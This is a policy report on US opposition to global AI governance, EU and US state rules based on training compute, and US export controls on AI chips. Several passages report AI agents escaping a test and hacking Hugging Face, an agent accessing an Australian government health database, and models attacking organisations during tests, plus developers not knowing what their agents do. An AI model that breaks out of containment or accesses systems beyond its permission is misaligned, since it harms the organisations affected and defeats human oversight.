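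The United States nevertheless signed the summit's declaration. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the text is non-binding and that China, Russia and Iran also signed it. Brookings found the US signature noteworthy because the United States had not signed the statement from the previous summit, in Paris. The "total" rejection therefore still allowed for a global text, as long as it was non-binding.

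The next statements came in June 2026 at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure the supplies needed to build AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction." This set a priority but did not rule out any institution. Later that day, his superior, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau, explicitly rejected global governance. He dismissed the "myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in a world AI cooperation organisation that China had proposed.

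The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed the Pax Silica declaration. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), the signatories committed to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That preference would not stop a signatory from joining a UN body.

President Trump and Kratsios both returned to the subject at the UN in September 2026. Trump had just asked the world to call AI "superintelligence," and Kratsios used the term when he addressed the Security Council on 23 September. He rejected any "globalist scheme of control," MeriTalk reported, and said that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future. According to the Turkish broadcaster A News, he also saw no reason for "new global governance structures." He accepted international dialogue as long as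 it did not "drift towards global governance." Bilateral deals also remained possible, and in the same period Washington agreed with Beijing on a channel for AI incidents.

Trump took the strongest position on 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States would not allow it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026).

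Neither Kratsios's 2025 speech nor his New Delhi speech defines "global governance", so the White House can decide case by case what the phrase covers. It has accepted non-binding texts and bilateral deals but has refused any arrangement in which an outside body could give orders. It is unclear whether it would accept an agency that only recorded accidents and had no power to give orders.

### How the refusal differs from the 2014 promise

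In 2014 NTIA held a defined role and could keep it until a plan met its conditions. The US government has no such role in AI that the rest of the world relies on and wants it to give up, so there is no handover that it could block or that others could secure by meeting its conditions.

The United States can easily keep its refusal of global AI governance by not joining international agreements, because a treaty generally binds only the states that join it. As a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it can also veto the council's binding decisions. A breach would be easy to see, since joining an international regulator is a public act, but no foreign government, company or voter has an obvious legal remedy if a president changes course.

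The refusal also covers different bodies from NTIA's. NTIA ruled out governments but welcomed a multistakeholder body, while Kratsios's 2025 wording would exclude even an AI version of ICANN if it claimed central control. His support for industry-led standards leaves room for a body that only coordinates.

NTIA was trying to reassure people, while Kratsios, like Schelling's house buyer, was trying to hold firm. Other governments have less reason to design a regulator around American membership if they believe the United States will never join. But the United States has made no visible commitment comparable to the buyer's bet.

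### What would make it costly to reverse

Officials have based the refusal on the president's authority. The October 2025 statement relies on his "clearly stated policy," and neither of Kratsios's two speeches cites a statute or executive order that forbids giving an international body authority over AI, though one may exist. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the aim of the July 2025 executive order on AI exports as worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. That aim promotes an alternative to UN rules but does not prohibit them, and a later president could revoke the order.

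American policy has already turned once. In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, noted that the speech of September 2025 struck a different tone from earlier US statements. A president who wanted to turn back could do some of it alone:

| Step | Who in Washington must agree | How the next president could undo it |
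|---|---|---|
| Attend talks, send experts or sign a non-binding declaration | The president | Alone |
| Make an agreement that needs no new law or money | The president | Usually alone, after any notice period |
| Join a body by treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Presidents have left treaties alone; the Supreme Court has not settled whether they may |
| Fund a body, or write its rules into US law | Congress, by statute | Only with Congress, if the statute requires payment or compliance |

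The Paris climate agreement shows how little the type of commitment in the second row binds anyone. Barack Obama joined the agreement in 2016 without a Senate vote, and Trump left it. Joe Biden began to rejoin on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second exit on the first day of his second term.

The United States would find it much harder to join a regulator with real powers. A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators voted. If the agreement limited military AI, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 might also apply. It bars militarily significant limits on US armaments unless the president uses the treaty process or Congress passes a law. These requirements long predate the speeches and are a firmer barrier.

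Congress could also forbid agencies to spend money on an international AI regulator, as it did for a time with NTIA's transfer. Such laws can bind a president who dislikes them. Two laws from the 1990s bar US funding for UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, the Obama administration had to stop paying US dues, although it wanted to continue.

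A US reversal would probably do little political damage. Trump has repeated the refusal so often that he would look inconsistent, but a successor would not, and voters might welcome a change after a serious AI accident. Delay could do more harm than the embarrassment of reversing, because if other countries build an institution in the meantime, a later administration would have to join on terms it did not write.

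### The case for refusing

The best argument for the refusal is that voters can remove a legislature that regulates AI badly, but not the head of an agency that answers to dozens of governments. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2026 that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. But the argument depends on the legislature acting, and in New Delhi Kratsios described a national framework that legislators were still building. He listed its aims as protecting children, workers and intellectual property and preventing censorship, and did not list preventing harm that American systems might do abroad.

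Supporters also fear that hostile governments would capture a global regulator, and a vote in November 2026 is some evidence for this. A General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). CNews counted 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

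The vote shows that a group led by authoritarian states can win where every country has one vote. But the draft mainly affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and gave nobody the power to regulate. A regulator could also use different voting rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reserves board seats for countries advanced in nuclear technology.

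Kratsios worries about capture by companies too. He argues that rules focused on speculative risks entrench the leading firms, presumably because large firms can more easily absorb compliance costs. In a 2025 speech, he also warned that centralisation makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest." The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the speech for making clear that the UN would not dictate American policy.

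The argument from innovation relies on a comparison with nuclear power, which Kratsios thinks fear held back for decades. Landau adds that companies, not governments, built the most advanced AI. The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because national regulators license reactors and the International Atomic Energy Agency does not. If excessive caution did hold nuclear power back, that is a reason to avoid strict rules at any level, not international rules in particular.

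### The case against

AI systems can do damage far from the voters who could hold their makers to account. On the day Kratsios spoke in 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by OpenAI, an American company, had accessed a government health statistics database. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) discusses this incident alongside the July attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Australians cannot vote for members of Congress, and although their government can pass its own laws, as Kratsios recommends, it cannot inspect a laboratory in California without American consent.

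Axios (2025) pointed out that if an AI disaster occurs, the United States may be outside any agreement that exists to deal with it. The incident channel with China partly addresses this concern, but other countries cannot use it to raise the alarm.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in New Delhi that a "handful of countries" could not decide AI's future, The Telegraph India reported. A UN advisory body found that 118 of the 193 member states were not represented in seven major AI governance initiatives (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Most of the 118 are poorer countries. At the Security Council in 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the power of a few countries and private companies over everyone else.

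The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, told the Council in 2026 that no single actor should dominate AI, and urged international cooperation. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), an opinion piece in Semafor, described the administration and its allies as "lonely." That fairly describes the mood in New York that week, but 35 countries had signed the American declaration three months earlier.

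### China's offer of UN oversight

China has taken the opposite public position. Speaking just before Kratsios in September 2025, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a "central role" for the UN in governing AI. A year later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as still "not opposed" to international oversight within a UN framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for limits and close cooperation, and accused certain major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. Mills reports that Beijing followed in October 2026 with a "Xiong'an Vision" that again put the UN at the centre of AI regulation.

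This openness commits China to very little so far. Ma's speech contains no offer to admit inspectors or obey a regulator's decisions. He wanted norms "based on broad consensus," which would let China hold up any rule it disliked. China would also gain from some of its own proposals. Ma attacked cutting supply chains and building "high fences around a small yard," a phrase that US officials had used for their technology restrictions. And while Washington refuses to take part, Beijing can support a strong UN regulator without much risk of being bound by one. The offer would mean more if China named a power over its own laboratories that it was willing to give up.

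### A body without the United States

The American position does not prevent other countries from creating an AI regulator among themselves. Demand for some kind of international action is growing. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate raised AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

Agreeing on a design would be harder. EconoTimes reports that the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Norway joined the United States in opposing the Russian draft in November, but often for different reasons. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained that the text was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks on it had properly begun. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully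 in the next UN dialogue. Many of these governments might support an international body designed by someone other than Russia.

Without American consent, such a body could not inspect laboratories in the United States, so it would learn of a breach there only from published information, leaks or damage abroad. It could fine an American company only where a member state had jurisdiction. Members would also risk their relations with the main supplier of advanced AI. Pax Silica already includes the EU, Britain, India and Japan. Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that critics call the group non-binding and US-centric, but its members want access to the supplies it exists to protect. Helberg has said that the United States will resist the "extraterritorial reach" of burdensome regulation, according to New India Abroad.

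Other countries have one strong form of leverage, their customers. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. A group of large markets could make access conditional on tests, records or safety rules without asking Washington to join an agreement. The European Union already does this on its own, and training compute is one of the measures it uses to decide which models face the strictest duties.

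## Who counts training compute under EU and US law

Under both EU law and the US state laws on advanced AI, the company that trains a model also counts the compute used. Regulators differ mainly in what they can do if they doubt the figure. The European Commission can demand records, test the model and fine the developer. California and New York rely much more on what the company publishes, and the federal government dropped its own reporting requirement in January 2025.

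### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the design of the model. It needs two numbers: the model's parameters, which are essentially its weights, and the tokens it was trained on, which are short pieces of text. To process one token, the network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, or 4 FLOP. This gives the usual approximation:

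**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 used in US laws.

The other method starts from the hardware:

**C = N × L × H × U**

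Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second and U is the share of that speed achieved. If the developer used 16,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, the chips would reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 65 days.

Outsiders can get badly wrong estimates from either formula. The first assumes that a model uses all its parameters on every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who used the total parameter count would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold. With the hardware formula, raising the assumed utilisation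 from 30% to 50% increases the estimate by two-thirds.

Another common mistake is to treat the legal thresholds as speeds. The EU threshold is a total of 10^25 operations over the whole of training, but *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes it as 10^25 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take ten billion chips of the kind in the example, all running at full speed.

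### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act is a binding EU regulation that applies to any company releasing a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

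Under the guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, so a model that just transcribes speech falls outside the rules however much compute its training took. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

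Stricter duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk specific to the most advanced models. Their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that lawmakers chose this initial threshold to capture the most advanced models.

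The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding the stricter duties by staying just under 10^25 FLOP. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the annex that lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users.

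#### What goes into the total

The general rule in the guidelines is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they give examples on both sides:

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
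| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate |
| Any other compute that directly updates the model's parameters | Failed experiments, and training helper models such as those that score answers |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It must also count the compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its attempts at tasks, because this updates the model's parameters.

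The exclusion for imitation (distillation) is the most important gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes a trillion tokens of private training text. Generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The small model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold, even though the model it learned from is far above the threshold. The small model would come under the stricter duties only if the Commission designated it.

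The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgment. This margin makes no difference for a model at 3.6 × 10^25, but a developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 for a model whose true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. The developer must document its method and assumptions, so the Commission could look for signs that it chose them to stay under the threshold.

#### Modified models

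Any further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model. A different company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the result only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines set the threshold at one-third of the original model's training compute. For the model in the example, that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

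A company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it must instead use a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. If the company exceeds the limit for a model with systemic risk, the stricter duties also apply to it.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use one-third of the original model's training compute. The rule spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but it is a poor way to identify dangerous modifications. If a model's weights are published, a company can train it to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that this changed the model's systemic risk significantly.

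#### When a developer must notify

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate chips long before a large run, so the guidelines call for an estimate of total compute before training starts. A developer that expects to stay under the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use, including after release. The notification gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how the developer reached it.

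The developer can argue in its notification that the model does not belong in the class. It has to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or otherwise poses no systemic risk, and the Commission will not accept safety measures as a reason. The stricter duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. "High-impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models. That standard rises as AI improves, so the argument should become easier to make for models only slightly above 10^25 FLOP.

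If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company, but it would first have to discover that the model had crossed the threshold.

#### Who may change the threshold

The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The provision (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) cites algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The 10^23 figure and the one-third rule appear only in the Commission's guidelines, so it can revise them without Parliament or the Council.

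The Act itself is harder to change, but its timetable has already changed. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes amendments that took effect in July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, until December 2027. The amendments did not delay the Commission's power to fine model developers, which took effect on schedule a few days later.

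### How the Commission can enforce the rules

Article 88 gives the Commission the sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National governments therefore cannot protect a favoured company by declining to investigate it.

Under Article 89, the AI Office monitors developers, and companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a separate whistleblower tool that lets engineers and contractors report anonymously. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers. Article 90 lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a model that is dangerous or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency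 rules*.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer. This is the most direct way to check a compute figure, since the request could cover chip logs and cloud bills. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. They can ask for access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also use Article 92 to investigate systemic risks after an alert from the panel. These evaluations show what a model can do but reveal little about how much compute was used to train it.

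Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores a corrective measure. The developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

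#### A worked example of the expected penalty

Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is €600 million. Skipping a required safety evaluation would let it release a model a month earlier, which would bring in €100 million. If the chance of detection is 20% and the Commission would fine half the breaches it detected, the chance of a fine is 10%. The expected fine is then €60 million, even if the Commission would impose the maximum. The developer gains by breaking the rule unless the political cost exceeds €40 million. If the chance of detection doubled to 40%, the expected fine would rise to €120 million, and the developer would comply.

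The Commission would rarely impose the maximum, particularly in a first case. The guidelines also let it reduce a fine for a company that has followed the code of practice, a voluntary document on how to comply. If the Commission imposed a quarter of the maximum, the expected fine in the original example would fall to €15 million.

Losing access to the market could cost the developer much more than a fine. If it earns €5 billion a year in the EU, all of it dependent on this model, a three-month suspension would cost it €1.25 billion, more than twice the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data protection company, told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

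### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) noted that these powers could add to tension between the EU and large American companies. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

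The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* says OpenAI and Anthropic received requests. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests.

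In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building secure test environments so that it need not rely only on developers' claims. The Commission's threats of fines are credible, at least against American technology companies in general, because in July it fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act.

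#### Whether the Act covers models in testing

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers disputed that it does, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act regulates models placed on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research or development before release.

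A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example.

The Commission's case is strongest when the escaped model comes from the same main training run as one already on sale. In its guidelines, the Commission treats every version that a developer makes from that run as the same model, from the start of training onwards, and expects the developer to manage the model's risks throughout. Its case is much weaker for a model that the developer has never released, because affecting a market is not obviously the same as being placed on it. A court may have to decide, and a developer that expected to win would have less reason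 to fear a fine.

#### The second round of questions

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the incidents. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the earlier requests and that the office was analysing their replies.

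Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. This seriously weakens a system that relies on self-reporting, because even an honest developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed.

She also said that requests for information always come first and that investigations remained possible. So three months after its powers began, the Commission was still at the earliest stage of enforcement. Officials have spoken publicly about safety, incidents and training data, but have not described any challenge to a developer's compute figure. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November to support full enforcement.

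### The federal reporting duty of 2023

For less than fifteen months, the US federal government required companies to report large training runs. President Biden introduced the requirement in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their plans, the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

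The order also required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). The government could then have compared two accounts of the same training run. But this check did not cover American developers, who did their own reporting.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the developers' reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule by 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order and so ended the reporting duty.

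### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to bring it closer to California's, takes effect in January 2027. Both use the 10^26 threshold from the federal order and reserve their main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million:

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
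|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| **Enforcer** | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
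| **Outside check on the developer** | The Commission can evaluate the model | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports. California also protects employees who report dangers, because they may be the only people able to contradict the company's account.

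The compute total in SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Unlike the EU, California cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would face the EU's strictest duties but none of SB 53's duties for frontier models.

The penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. For the company with an annual turnover of 20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that. Even if California were certain to detect and punish the breach in the earlier example, a single fine would be about a hundredth of what the company gained. A developer might commit several violations and would also have to consider lawsuits and lost customers, but these laws still depend much more on embarrassment than on fines.

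Illinois lawmakers have taken up frontier AI in SB 315. A state audit requirement matters for compute counting only if the auditor can see the training logs. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan would have to accept the company's word on whether a model had crossed the compute threshold.

### Federal preemption

Congress can pass a law that preempts state AI laws. An early attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

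In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. He threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would replace state laws with a national framework, which Kratsios later described in New Delhi.

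The order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind developers unless Congress preempts them, a court strikes them down or the states drop them. The task force could argue that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders or that its law conflicts with a federal one. The second argument is hard to make against compute-reporting laws while no federal reporting duty exists.

Preemption would not necessarily weaken oversight, because a federal law could give one agency the power to inspect training records and test models, which neither California nor New York has given its regulators. Preemption would do harm if it removed the state duties without comparable replacements. Developers selling in Europe would still have to count their compute for the Commission.

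### How far regulators depend on the developer's count

California's law depends on the compute count more than the others do, because the number of operations determines whether its duties for frontier models apply at all. Usually only the developer knows that number. The attorney general can investigate, but needs a reason to suspect the company. New York's oversight office may develop more expertise, but it will also start with what companies tell it.

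The Commission depends on the developer for the initial notification and most of the evidence. It can then demand records and, if it still doubts the figure, designate the model on other grounds. A false count would therefore protect a developer less in Europe than in California, though the Commission might not notice it for several months.

The largest developers have little reason to lie about their total training compute, because their best models are far above the thresholds and they advertise how advanced these models are. Self-reporting is less reliable for a company whose model is near a threshold, or for one that trains a model for internal use and never announces it.

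Cloud companies could provide an independent check. Heim and colleagues argue that these companies already hold billing records and basic data on how customers use their chips. This would probably be enough to distinguish a large training run from ordinary use and measure its compute, without reading the customer's code or data. The paper criticises the EU's proposed Act and the 2023 US order for lacking practical means of detection, such as random spot checks.

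This would work best for developers that rent their chips. Google and Meta run their own data centres, so each would be reporting on itself, even if the duties applied to them as Heim and colleagues want. A developer could also divide its work between several providers or move it to a country with weaker rules. A regulator that can punish a company afterwards may be able to tolerate these gaps, but rival states using compute accounting to check compliance with a treaty would need much stronger evidence.

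### Whether FLOP still track capability

Lawmakers chose training compute because developers can estimate it once they have reserved their chips, before there is a model whose capabilities can be tested. Compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number. The guidelines include a model with 600 million parameters that took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

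The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and the proxy is becoming less accurate as more efficient training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in mid-2024 could be matched two years later with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold.

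DeepSeek showed that this was a practical problem. In January 2025 it released R1, a model built on DeepSeek-V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests of mathematics and coding. Training V3 had used about a third of the compute set as the EU threshold. Analyses by the law firm Pinsent Masons and in LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) soon considered what such gains meant for the Act. LexisNexis identified efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to the threshold. It also warned that the Commission was under-resourced, which matters because the Commission's answer to a poor threshold is to examine models individually, and that takes more staff than reading a compute figure.

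The threshold can also catch too many models. Several flagship systems had passed 10^25 FLOP by early 2025, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI that LexisNexis cites. As the largest developers use more compute, a model just above the line will fall further behind the most advanced ones. Raising the threshold would spare that model's developer some unnecessary work but miss more small, efficient models, so no single number can fix both problems.

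EU and Californian law both count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses when it answers a question. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they reason for longer. A 400-billion-parameter model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^16 to write 100,000, so the developer can use a hundred times as much compute on each answer without adding to the training total. Better tools, or many copies working together, can also make a model more capable after the developer has filed its notification.

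Compute is still useful for deciding which models a regulator should look at first. Few companies can afford very large training runs, so the threshold identifies most of the leading developers with little effort. But falling below the threshold is a poor reason to stop examining a model. The Commission can add benchmarks to the test or designate such a model itself. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

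## Controls on the sale of AI chips

US export controls can prevent a developer from obtaining AI chips, while the compute thresholds in EU and state law do not limit how many it may buy. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so these controls are the main binding rule on who may obtain large amounts of AI compute. They bind sellers and buyers much more tightly than they bind the US government, which changed its policy repeatedly between 2022 and 2026.

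### How a licence requirement works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the export rules. An exporter must check what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it, because any of these can trigger a licence requirement.

BIS ranks AI chips by total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a popular chip for training, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest category starts at a TPP of 4,800.

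The exporter applies to BIS for a license, and BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under the published policy, officials presume they will deny applications for some buyers and review others case by case. The strictest treatment applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

The rules still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A dealer in Singapore who resells one to a Chinese company needs a licence, just as an American exporter would. The rules also cover chips that factories in Taiwan make with American technology.

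#### What each company must do

A chip designer must classify its products, screen its buyers and apply for licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added duties for the factories that make and package chips for other companies. Since January 2025, they have had to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order restricted chips by describing them as something else. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

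A reseller must not sell a chip that it knows is bound for a forbidden user. It counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability that this is so, which means it cannot protect itself by declining to ask. Since November 2026, companies that run data centres have also had to find out who owns their customers, and may need a licence to serve them.

#### Penalties

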